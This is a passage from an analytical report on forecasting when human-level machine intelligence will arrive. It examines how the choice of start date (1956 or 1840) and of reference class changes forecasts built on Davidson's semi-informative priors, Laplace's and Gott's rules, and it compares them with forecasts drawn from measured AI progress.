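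This matters for 1840 because the count from that date begins with a transformation, the Industrial Revolution. If the 186 years from 1840 to the end of 2026 contain no new transformation, the formula gives a 5.1% chance of one in the following ten years. A forecaster who mistakenly counts the starting event as a success gets 9.9%, nearly twice as much.

The MTAIR contributors avoid the mistake because their record begins with the origin of humans, which is not one of their two transformations. A forecaster who follows Hanson in treating the rise of human hunters as a transformation would have to leave it out of the count, because the record begins with it.

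The problem doesn't arise for 1956, because founding a field doesn't achieve its goal. With no successes in 70 years, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of HLMI in the next ten years. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, is too optimistic about goals that looked distant from the start, and they refer readers to methods like Davidson's for such goals.

### One class's date with another's rate

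A start date belongs with the rate of success that comes from the same way of classifying the goal. The MTAIR contributors pair them correctly, and the table shows their two results alongside the incorrect pairings.

| | Count from 1956 | Count from 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Research-field rate (N = 44) | 0.91% | 0.44% |
| Transformation rate (N = 143) | 0.48% | 0.31% |

These are chances of HLMI in 2022. The incorrect pairings match a rate with the wrong start date, though their results look like sensible compromises because they fall between the two correct ones. One pairing applies the research-field rate, which describes what happens when people are working on a problem, to the years since 1840, even though nobody was working on HLMI for most of the years between 1840 and 1956. The other applies the rate for transformations to a count that leaves out those 116 years, when another transformation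 could have happened.

Davidson's ceiling of 1/130 applies to the first year of AI research, so using it with a count that begins in that year is not a mixed pairing of this kind.

### Does any class have the right answer?

Even when each date has the right rate, the two classes give answers that differ by a factor of three. This is an example of the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live to eighty. The records give one answer for smokers and another for marathon runners, and there may be too few marathon-running smokers to give a third.

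Philosophers usually see this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A subjectivist forecaster could say that 0.9% is simply how strongly they believe HLMI will arrive in a given year. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, nobody else has a reason to act on that number. If evidence from past cases has to support the belief, the forecaster still has to choose which cases to use.

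*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts should constrain it. More sophisticated statistics can't settle it for HLMI either. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a large number of predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one.

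Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic, so that a probability is always the chance of one thing given another. On this view, the chance of HLMI is 0.9% given its description as a research goal and 0.3% given its description as a transformation, and the two figures don't contradict each other. Hájek accepts that this leaves open the practical question of which condition to use when making a decision.

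Historical research can only partly settle the choice between 1956 and 1840. Historians might show that AI research began in 1954 or that the Industrial Revolution ended in 1830, but they can't show that HLMI is a research goal and not a transformation, because it would be both. The consistency requirement excludes the mixed pairings and leaves the forecaster with two usable forecasts.

### Weighting the forecasts

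A forecaster who takes both classes seriously should calculate a forecast for each, using that class's own start date and rate, and then average the results, weighted by how much trust each class deserves. The MTAIR figures give a 0.61% chance of HLMI in 2022 with equal weights, and a 0.79% chance with 80% of the weight on the research-field class.

Averaging 1956 and 1840 instead would be meaningless. The midpoint, 1898, marks neither the founding of AI as a field nor the end of a transformation. No comparison case has an equivalent date, so there is no rate to apply from 1898.

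Davidson combines his classes by judgement instead of a formula, which suits his material because two of the four provide only upper limits, and an upper limit can't be averaged like a forecast. The weights in a formal average are also provisional, because further years without HLMI are stronger evidence against a class that implies an earlier arrival.

The classes also share some of their evidence, because steam power is both one of Davidson's 11 research successes and a large part of the Industrial Revolution. Agreement between the two classes is therefore less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be.

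The type of average can matter more than the weights. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) pools estimates of the risk from AI rather than of when HLMI will arrive. One set ranges from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Its weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, but its weighted geometric mean, found by multiplying the estimates together and taking a root, is 0.0141%, because very small estimates pull a geometric mean down sharply. The two MTAIR figures have a geometric mean of 0.53%, close to their arithmetic mean of 0.61%. If the weights represent the chance that each class is the right guide, the arithmetic mean is correct, because the overall chance of HLMI is the sum of the chances under each class, each multiplied by its class's weight.

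## How much does the choice of date change the forecast?

With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 1840 lowers the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The start date matters far more for a forecaster who initially expected quick success. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the same change lowers the forecast from 20% to 8%.

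### 1956 and 1840 side by side

The table shows the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036, with one virtual success. The first column of results is Davidson's. The other three are new calculations that use his formula with different numbers of failed years. The last two columns assume that 2026 ends without HLMI, which would make 70 failed years since 1956 and 186 since 1840.

| First-trial probability | From 1956, none by end of 2020 | From 1840, none by end of 2020 | From 1956, none by end of 2026 | From 1840, none by end of 2026 |
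|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 8.1% | 12% | 5.1% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In the top row, the 1956 forecast is 2.4 times the 1840 forecast. The ratio falls to 1.6 in the second row, 1.3 in the third and 1.1 in the last.

Davidson explains the pattern with the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, the ten dry days lower the estimate for tomorrow to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, they lower it only to 1/60, because ten dry days in a row are not unusual in a country where it seldom rains.

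The same thing happens with HLMI. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of HLMI by 2036 is the number of years remaining divided by N + 79 for a 1956 start, or by N + 195 for an 1840 start. The earlier start adds 116 to the denominator, which more than doubles it when N is 2 but increases it by only about a tenth when N is 1000.

Waiting six years shrinks both forecasts to ten sixteenths of what they were, because only the number of years remaining changes. The ratio between them stays the same. Davidson ran a similar update on his full model, which also counts research effort and computing power. If HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

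A longer horizon narrows the relative gap only slightly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of HLMI by 2100, given none by 2020, is 18% from 1956 and 14% from 1840. Using half a virtual success widens the relative gap, because every failure then counts double. The forecasts for 2036 become 3.6% from 1956 and 2.3% from 1840.

The date matters more in the MTAIR model, whose baselines set a higher initial chance of success than Davidson's does. For 2027 to 2036, its research-field class gives an 8.1% chance of HLMI, counting from 1956, and its transformation class gives 3.0%, counting from 1840. Changing only the date in the first calculation to 1840 would lower the chance to 4.2%, and changing only the baseline to the transformation class's would lower it to 4.5%. So the date accounts for about half of the difference between the two estimates, and the baselines account for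 the rest.

### Trading the date against the first-trial probability

The formula adds N to the number of failures, so 116 extra failures have the same effect as raising N by 116. Starting in 1840 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore the same as starting in 1956 with 1/416. Both give a 3.2% chance by 2036, and the two forecasts will stay equal however many more years of failure follow. With half a virtual success, the 116 years count as 232, and the equivalent first-trial probability for 1956 is 1/532.

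Restating the 1840 start this way makes it easier to judge. The next table shows what each first-trial probability becomes in 1956, after 116 years of failure, and what the 1956 value implies for the first hundred years of AI research.

| First-trial probability | Equivalent in 1956 if the count starts in 1840 | Success in the field's first century, 1956 start | Success in the field's first century, 1840 start |
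|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/118 | 99% | 46% |
| 1/100 | 1/216 | 50% | 32% |
| 1/300 | 1/416 | 25% | 19% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1116 | 9% | 8% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, then, choosing between 1956 and 1840 amounts to deciding whether a new and serious research field had a 25% or a 19% chance of reaching its central aim within a century. Nobody knows the success rate of ambitious fields that precisely. The change from 1/300 to 1/416 is a factor of only 1.4, while Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability changes the forecast by a factor of six.

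The top row, unlike the others, depends heavily on the date. Laplace's rule gives absurdly high odds for a field's first century when the count starts in 1956 and fairly sensible ones when it starts in 1840. This isn't a reason to choose 1840, because the earlier date just happens to lower the odds by about as much as the rule overstates them. A forecaster who wants lower odds can choose a lower first-trial probability instead.

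The equivalence also means that a forecaster can count the same pessimism twice. Suppose a forecaster lowers the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/416 because they think the long wait before 1956 shows that HLMI is hard. The forecast falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. If the forecaster then moves the start date to 1840, it falls again, to 2.6%, although the evidence has not changed.

Forecasters can keep the choice of start date from changing the forecast by first deciding what the chance of HLMI in 1957 should have been, then working backwards. To get 1/300 in 1957, a forecaster counting from 1840 needs a first-trial probability of 1/184 in 1841. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.2% whether the count starts in 1840 or 1956.

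The first-trial probability is also easy to confuse with the forecast. Epoch AI writes that Davidson settles on a first-trial probability of 4%, but 4% is roughly his forecast for 2036 when a trial is a calendar year. With a 1956 start, a first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would give a forecast of 15% for 2036. This mistake changes the forecast far more than choosing 1840 would.

### Dates from 5000 BC to 2000

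Davidson compares 1956 with four other dates, whose merits an earlier section weighed. The table gives his figures for HLMI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020, with a row for 1840 worked out from the same formula:

| Start date | Starting at 1/50 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
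| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1840 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

At 1/1000, any start date between 1945 and 2000 gives 1.5%, so a forecaster that sceptical doesn't need to decide whether to count from the first digital computer, the Dartmouth workshop or the arrival of affordable brain-scale computing.

The 5000 BC row varies just as little, for the opposite reason. Seven thousand failures outweigh any first-trial probability in the table, so starting at 1/50 or 1/1000 gives nearly the same forecast. Counting from 1840 falls between these extremes. With 180 failures by 2020 and an N of 300, both the failures and the initial estimate substantially affect the result.

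The highest forecasts combine a late start date with a high first-trial probability. A long run of failures would greatly reduce an initial probability of 1/50, but a start in 2000 leaves only 20 years of them.

### When early years count for less

The 5000 BC row is misleading because it gives ancient years full weight. Davidson prefers to count each of them as a small fraction of a trial, and he tries three ways of setting the fraction:

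- World population, on the reasoning that twice as many people should make twice as much progress.
- Growth of the world economy, which he thinks tracks technology better but is hard to measure for ancient times.
- Growth of income per head in France, which stands in for progress at the technological frontier. He chose France because it has usable data and was fairly close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

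In each case he scales the weights so that the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The nearly seven thousand years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by French income. The measures he considers most relevant also have the least reliable data, so he presents all three and leaves the choice to the reader.

| Start date and weighting | Starting at 1/2 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 |
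|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC, by population | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 5000 BC, by economic growth | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC, by French income | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 1956, no earlier years counted | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

At 1/300, weighting the years raises the forecast from 0.22% to about 3%. Davidson concludes that even a very early start date cannot lower the forecast much below 1%, and that it is mainly a reason to avoid the top of his range.

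The weighted figures also cast doubt on the plain count from 1840. At 1/300, that count gives 3.2%, hardly more than the 2.7% to 3.1% from weighting all the years since 5000 BC. A forecaster who gives each year since 1840 full weight is therefore almost as pessimistic as one who includes all of recorded history at reduced weight. Victorian years should also get less weight if Bronze Age years do.

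Davidson doesn't say how many trials fall between 1840 and 1956, but round population figures give a rough answer. The world had about 1.2 billion people in 1840, 1.65 billion in 1900, 2.8 billion in 1956 and 7.8 billion in 2020. The average was therefore about 1.4 billion from 1840 to 1900, 2.1 billion from 1900 to 1956, and 5.2 billion from 1956 to 2020. This puts about 200 billion person-years between 1840 and 1956, and dividing by 5.2 billion gives roughly 40 trials instead of 116. A 10% error in the 1840 figure would change the total by less than one trial.

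| First-trial probability | From 1956 | From 1840, weighted by population | From 1840, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For a forecaster using 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 1840 lowers the forecast by about a tenth with the weights and about a quarter without them. If 2026 ends without HLMI, the weighted 1840 count gives 2.4% for the following ten years, and the 1956 count gives 2.6%. The result does not depend much on the exact number of trials. Even if the period held 60 trials, the forecast from the end of 2020 would be 3.6%.

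Davidson is inconsistent in weighting only the years before 1956 and counting each year after 2020 as one trial. The world will have about 8.4 billion people on average between 2021 and 2036, so a strict population weighting would count each of those years as about 1.6 trials. That would raise the forecast at 1/300 to 6.6% with a 1956 start and 6.0% with an 1840 start. Both figures are well above the unweighted ones, but the earlier start still lowers the forecast by only about a tenth.

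Population is also a crude guide to how close anyone was to building HLMI. It makes sense for the transformation class, where an inventor anywhere might have started the next upheaval. For the research-field class, the number of people working on AI matters instead, and that number was zero before the 1940s.

### Counting research effort instead of years

Davidson therefore repeats the forecast with two other kinds of trial. One is the 1% increase in total research effort described earlier. He derives this definition from a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

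rate of improvement in technology = δ × L × A<sup>φ</sup>

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes new discoveries easier and negative if it makes them harder. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a fairly steady percentage rate, which suggests that φ is less than 1.

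If so, adding up the research over time makes A proportional to R<sup>1/(1−φ)</sup>, where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Every 1% increase in R then improves technology by the same percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing HLMI, so the chance is also the same for every 1% increase in R.

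That last assumption is the debatable one. He defends it because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because each additional 1% of progress seems to bring a similar number of impressive breakthroughs.

To set the first-trial probability, he asks how fast a typical field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States rose by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he would want the new definition to give the same forecast as counting calendar years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades before his study. At 11% growth, a calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

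Converting these trials back into years of a typical field makes the date's effect easiest to follow. The conversion below is a reconstruction, but it reproduces Davidson's results.

| Growth of AI research | First-trial probability, per calendar year | Start date | Failures by 2020, in typical years | Opportunities 2021–2036, in typical years | HLMI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
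| 11% a year | 1/300 | 1956 | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 11% a year | 1/300 | 2000 | 50 | 40 | 10% |
| 16% a year | 1/100 | 1956 | 226 | 56 | 15% |
| 16% a year | 1/100 | 2000 | 71 | 56 | 25% |

Fast growth means more opportunities in the future, which raises the forecast, but also more failures in the past, which lowers it. Starting the count in 2000 keeps all the future opportunities and drops most of the failures, so Davidson's high estimate rises from 15% to 25%. His central estimate rises only from 8% to 10%, because it uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, at which the past failures had lowered the forecast less.

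Steady growth in the field, however fast, cannot by itself raise the forecast from 1956 above 16/80, or 20%, because 64 of the 80 years between 1956 and 2036 had already passed without success by the end of 2020. This limit is roughly equal to Laplace's figure. With a start in 2000, the limit is 16/36, or 44%.

The boost depends heavily on taking 4.3% as the typical growth rate. Some individual fields grew at 8.6%. If that was typical, AI's growth is much less remarkable, and the central estimate with a 1956 start would be 5.1% instead of 8%.

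None of this supports starting in 1840. If trials consist of AI research, moving the start date back from 1940 to 1840 barely changes the forecast, because almost no AI research took place in those years.

### Counting computing power

In the other definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson starts with $1 of computing at 1956 prices and ends in 2020 with GPT-3, whose computing he estimates cost about $4.6 million. Over the same period, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 10<sup>11</sup>. Together, these changes increased the computation used by nearly eighteen orders of magnitude.

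Davidson needs to convert growth in computation into an equivalent amount of research. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in the same time, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computation counts for about as much as eleven years of work in a typical field.

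With a start in 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, the forecast probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2036 is 7% if the largest system costs $100 million by then, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so developers had already passed the lower figure by that year.

Davidson also tries two biological guesses, and comparing them shows how much the choice of date can change the forecast. The optimistic guess gives an even chance of HLMI by the time developers use about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. The pessimistic guess gives an even chance only at 10<sup>41</sup> operations, an estimate of all the computation animal nervous systems performed over evolution.

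Surprisingly, the optimistic guess gives a lower forecast for 2036 (12%) than the pessimistic one (about 17%). The optimistic count starts from $1 of computing in 1956, so it includes nearly eighteen tenfold increases without success, each counted as a failure. The pessimistic count starts at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the two-week threshold described earlier, which developers had passed by only two or three tenfold increases in 2020. The two guesses put the even chance at similar distances from their own starting points, roughly eighteen and twenty tenfold increases, so nearly all of the difference between the forecasts comes from how many failures each one counts.

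In Davidson's summary table, a late start raises the high estimate for computing power from 22% to 28%. The column heading dates the late start to 2000, but a note in the version on Open Philanthropy's website says this row uses a computing threshold instead. According to the same note, the 22% already gives half its weight to the late start, and the 28% gives it full weight.

That does not quite match the rest of the study. With one virtual success, a separate comparison gives 22% when a late start gets no weight and 25% when it gets half. With half a virtual success and half weight on a late start, the forecast is 22%, so the note may refer to that result.

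Part of the rise to 28% comes not from the date but from assuming that success will probably come before a known limit. The figure matches Davidson's result for a model that spreads most of its probability evenly over the tenfold increases between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> operations, with 20% left over for anything higher. In this model, each failure makes the next trial slightly more likely to succeed because fewer possibilities remain, whereas in his usual framework each failure makes the next trial less likely to succeed.

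### Spreading belief over several dates

When a forecaster divides belief among several start dates, the weights must change as failures accumulate. In a simple example from Open Philanthropy's version of the study, one calculation puts the chance of seeing no HLMI by 2020 at 50% and another puts it at 25%. If the forecaster trusted them equally beforehand, the absence of HLMI by 2020 shifts their weights to 67% and 33%, respectively.

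At first Davidson thought this step was optional. He changed his mind after working through an example in which Alex has a red button and gives equal weight to two theories about it. One says that each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound, and the other says that the button never makes any sound. If Alex keeps his weights fixed, he will give every press a 25% chance of a pop, however many silent presses he has seen. The chance of silence on the first three presses is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button will stay silent for ever, which means the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. Someone could exploit this contradiction by offering him bets.

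Past failures are weaker evidence against a forecast with a late start date, because few of them happened after that date. In one comparison, Davidson gives equal weight to his usual calendar-year forecast and a forecast based on fast-growing research. If the second forecast starts in 1956, the failures up to 2020 cut its weight from 50% to 38%. If it starts in 2000, its weight falls only to 48%.

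Early dates have the opposite problem when the forecaster allows that nobody may ever build HLMI. Davidson tries giving that possibility an initial weight of 20%. With a 1956 start and 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise that weight to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. Counting from 1840 would raise the weight to 29% and lower the forecast from 3.2% to 2.3%. The earlier date makes HLMI look both harder and more likely to be impossible, though nobody was trying to build it for most of those extra years.

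The two MTAIR classes show how the weights on 1956 and 1840 would shift as years pass without HLMI. Suppose that at the end of 1956 a forecaster gave both classes equal weight. Under the research-field class, which has the higher success rate, the chance of getting through the next 70 years without HLMI was only 38%. Under the transformation class, which already included 116 years without another transformation, it was 79%. If 2026 ends without HLMI, the weights move to 33% for the research-field class and 67% for the transformation class. The combined chance of HLMI between 2027 and 2036 is then 4.6%, compared with 5.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

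The result depends on whether the equal weights already reflect what happened after 1840. If they don't, the forecaster must also test the transformation class against the years from 1840 to 1956. That class gives a 43% chance of no HLMI over the whole period, close to the research-field class's 38%. The weights therefore change little, to 47% for the research-field class and 53% for the transformation class, and the combined forecast is 5.4%. Someone choosing weights today already knows that no third transformation followed the Industrial Revolution before 1956. If that knowledge influenced the weights, using the same years to revise them would count the evidence twice.

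## Does elapsed time still tell us much when progress can be observed directly?

Every forecast in this report so far would be the same whether AI systems had improved enormously since 1956 or not at all. Davidson designed his method that way, and he says the more someone trusts evidence of actual progress, the less they should rely on his result. Some critics go further and doubt that elapsed time is informative about an invention even when we know nothing else.

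### Research builds on earlier research

Davidson's formula treats each year as another trial with the same unknown chance of success. An online critic objected that no invention works like that, because the first attempts have almost no chance and success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Inventors in ancient Greece, the critic argued, could not have made an electric light bulb in centuries of trying. Another commenter offered Thomas Edison as a counterexample, since he tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each with about the same chance of working as the last. The critic accepted the example but pointed out that Edison's search was a short period at the end of a long history.

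If the critic is right, the count should begin only when that last stretch begins, a moment that people can identify only in hindsight.

Davidson replies with the models described earlier, in which success requires several steps. He gives them the same chance of success in the first century as his simple model. With ten steps, the yearly chance starts far lower than the simple model's, overtakes it after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of about two of it.

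The reply depends on fixing the chance of success over the first century. Someone who thinks HLMI needs a hundred separate achievements and fixes the chance over 500 years instead can get a much lower forecast for 2036. Davidson thinks confidence in that view would be unreasonable, but he gives it some weight.

He also tests how much the shape of the model matters. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his forecast for 2036 is 4.2%. If the forecaster learned nothing from failure, the forecast would be 5.2% and the start date would have no effect. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same change raises the forecast from 8.9% to 15%, so the objection applies more strongly to optimistic forecasters.

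The complaint that research has no clear "first trial" is easier to answer. A forecaster can drop trials and state directly how likely HLMI is to take 50 years, 100 years or 1,000, but they still need a start date from which to count those years.

### Gott's rule and Caves's dogs

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a simpler way to estimate how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of it. If you are, its remaining life will be between a third of its current age and three times that age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

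The rule's estimates of the wait for HLMI are very sensitive to the start date, because each is a multiple of the time elapsed. The table assumes that 2026 ends without HLMI.

| Count from | Years waited | Middle 50% range for the remaining wait | Chance of HLMI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 23 to 210 years | 12.5% |
| 1840 | 186 | 62 to 558 years | 5.1% |

The last column matches the results of Sevilla and Erdil's rule for a record with no successes.

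Carlton Caves, a physicist, objected in 2000 that Gott's rule leaves out whatever we know about the thing in question. He listed two dozen dogs, picked the six over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott that each would die before doubling its age. Gott declined the bets. His rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would expect Caves to win nearly every bet. Caves also showed that the rule is sound only for someone who knows of no typical time scale for the process.

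Davidson's objection that Laplace's rule makes early success too likely also applies to Gott's rule. After one year of failure, Gott's rule gives an even chance of success in the next. Davidson's own formula approximates Gott's rule only once the number of failures is much larger than N.

A forecast with N at 300 and 70 failures since 1956 is far from that point. The MTAIR transformation class, with N at 143 and 186 failures since 1840, is much closer. An early start date therefore makes a forecast more vulnerable to Caves's criticism, because more of the answer comes from duration alone.

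Gott's rule also assumes that the present is a random moment in the wait. Assuming instead that anyone asking about HLMI is a random member of all the people who will ever ask makes the start date hardly matter, but it would have produced wrong forecasts in the past. If the number of people asking grows by 11% a year until HLMI arrives, half of them ask in the last 6.6 years and very few in the early decades. Someone who reasoned this way in 1980 would have expected HLMI by about 1987, and the argument would have failed again in every later decade of the century.

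### The academic reviews

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson each reviewed Davidson's study, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed it jointly. Halpern called it the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, though he would not bet money on the conclusions. He did not dispute the 1956 start date, but was more worried about events that change the chance of success along the way, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war over a breakthrough. He pointed out that if HLMI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster should recalculate after each one.

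It follows, though Halpern did not draw this conclusion, that a real breakthrough works rather like a new start date, because the failures before it are weaker evidence about what comes after. Davidson's isolated forecaster can't adjust for this because the forecaster doesn't hear about breakthroughs.

Halpern also disliked reducing everything to a single probability. He would keep several weighted forecasts and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson replied with an example. Suppose preparing for HLMI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far off, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. HLMI is far off in four of five equally weighted forecasts and near in the fifth. Preparing is then worth 0.6 on average, less than the 1 from not preparing, so someone who maximises the average does not prepare. But not preparing could fall short of the better choice by 2, and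 preparing by at most 1, so someone following Halpern's rule prepares.

Someone who decides this way would lose useful information by blending the 1956 and 1840 forecasts into one number. If the danger is being unprepared, the forecast with the earlier arrival should count for more than its weight in an average.

Hájek and Strasser objected to giving a final figure to one decimal place, 7.3%, when the considerations behind it were so vague. Their criticism also applies to the comparison between start dates, because the central estimates for the ten years to 2036 are 2.6% counting from 1956 and 2.0% counting from 1840, a difference of less than one percentage point.

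Hanson's comment in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) was about presentation. It contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the outset, with papers that scatter the key assumptions and make readers search for them. The start date is a good example of a scattered assumption. Davidson justifies 1956 in a sentence near the beginning, compares other dates much later, and explains some of the thresholds behind them only in footnotes.

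Another objection is that the low first-trial probability already reflects the failures to build HLMI. People call HLMI highly ambitious partly because 64 years of work had not produced it by 2020, so a forecaster who lowers the probability again for those 64 years counts them twice. But a machine that could do all human work was plainly ambitious in 1956, before anyone had failed to build one. Still, a first-trial probability chosen in 2020 may be somewhat too low because it partly reflects those failures.

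### When the remaining work is visible

Davidson does not recommend his method for every forecast. It would be silly to predict the next iPhone's release from the gaps between earlier ones if Apple had already announced the date. People should extrapolate when they can measure their progress and its speed, as with the number of transistors on a chip. When a goal has obvious precursors, as a colony on Mars does, elapsed time is more useful for predicting when the precursors will appear than for predicting the goal itself.

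One of his appendices shows how much even a little knowledge of the remaining work can change the answer. He assumes that HLMI still requires several independent tasks and that researchers have attempted each since 1956. He then applies Laplace's rule to each task separately, which gives each a probability of one half of success on the first trial.

| Tasks known to remain in 2020 | HLMI by the end of 2036 | HLMI by 2120 |
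|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

The forecast for 2036 is divided by five if two tasks remain instead of one. Moving the start date from 1956 to 1840 has a smaller effect, dividing the forecast by about two and a half even under Laplace's rule, where the date matters most.

The table's figures are also exaggerated. The model gives the same answer when three tasks remain, whether researchers started with three or have completed 997 of a thousand. Most people would take 997 successes as a sign that the last three were within reach. A forecaster who can see progress has to judge how much one success raises the chance of the next, which the formula doesn't estimate.

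Davidson suggests a simple correction for anyone who can see that HLMI is not imminent, which is to count the coming years as failures in advance. If a reader in 2021 looked at the best systems and ruled out HLMI before the end of 2025, this correction would lower Davidson's estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The correction can account for evidence that success is some years away, but not for evidence that it is getting closer. At the end of 2020, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 1956 start gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2383. If 2026 ends without HLMI, that date becomes 2395. With an 1840 start, it moves from 2499 to 2511 over the same period. Each year without success makes the date two years later, however much AI improved that year.

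### Forecasts that use measured progress

Other forecasts have moved the opposite way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and report that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than a 2022 survey, but it doesn't reflect the three years of progress since then.

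The review's chapter on methods covers surveys, forecasting crowds and markets, models of computing power, extrapolation of measured trends, and signals from investment. It has no section on forecasting from elapsed time. This seems to fairly reflect how little the method now contributes to the debate, though Davidson meant it only as a starting point.

Forecasts based on measured trends don't need a date for the start of AI research. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR published a study of the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do them. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was roughly an hour for the best model. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings away, so at that rate agents would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2029. This calculation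 uses only the current task length, the doubling time and the target length, so the result would be the same if AI research had begun in 1840.

A forecaster still has to decide whether a machine that completes half of such tasks has reached human level, and whether software is a good guide to other work. Sarma and colleagues recommend following measures like this one, among other signals. They also say that anyone with a distant forecast should reconsider if AI systems finish software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. A forecast based on counting the years since 1956 would not change after either event.

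The newer methods have serious weaknesses of their own. According to the review, the field has almost no resolved forecasts to judge forecasters by, and leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years. People with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions. These weaknesses are the best reason to keep an outside view as a backup, since an outside view does not depend on any of the disputed measurements.

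Karnofsky, who jointly ran Open Philanthropy when he wrote *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses Davidson's figures as a burden of proof, meaning a starting probability that sets how strong the other evidence must be. He put the chance of AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures were 13% and 20%. Karnofsky calls this "not much lower", which understates the gap. To get from Davidson's figures to his, the other evidence must be seven or eight times as likely if such AI arrives by those dates as if it doesn't.

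The same calculation shows how much the start date matters to someone with direct evidence. Counting from 1956 with 1/300, the chance of HLMI between 2027 and 2036 is 2.6%. To raise that to 50%, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely if HLMI is coming in those years as if it isn't. Counting from 1840, it must be about 49 times as likely. Hardly anyone could tell whether the strength of the evidence from recent progress falls between these two figures.

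The gap is wider with the MTAIR figures, at about 11 times for the research-field class from 1956 and 33 times for the transformation class from 1840. Moderately strong evidence could therefore persuade a forecaster who starts from one class but not a forecaster who starts from the other.

### Spending has outrun the assumptions

Davidson's method can account for one kind of new evidence since 2020, the growth in spending on computing. In his central case, the most anyone would spend on computing to develop a single system reaches $1 billion by 2036.

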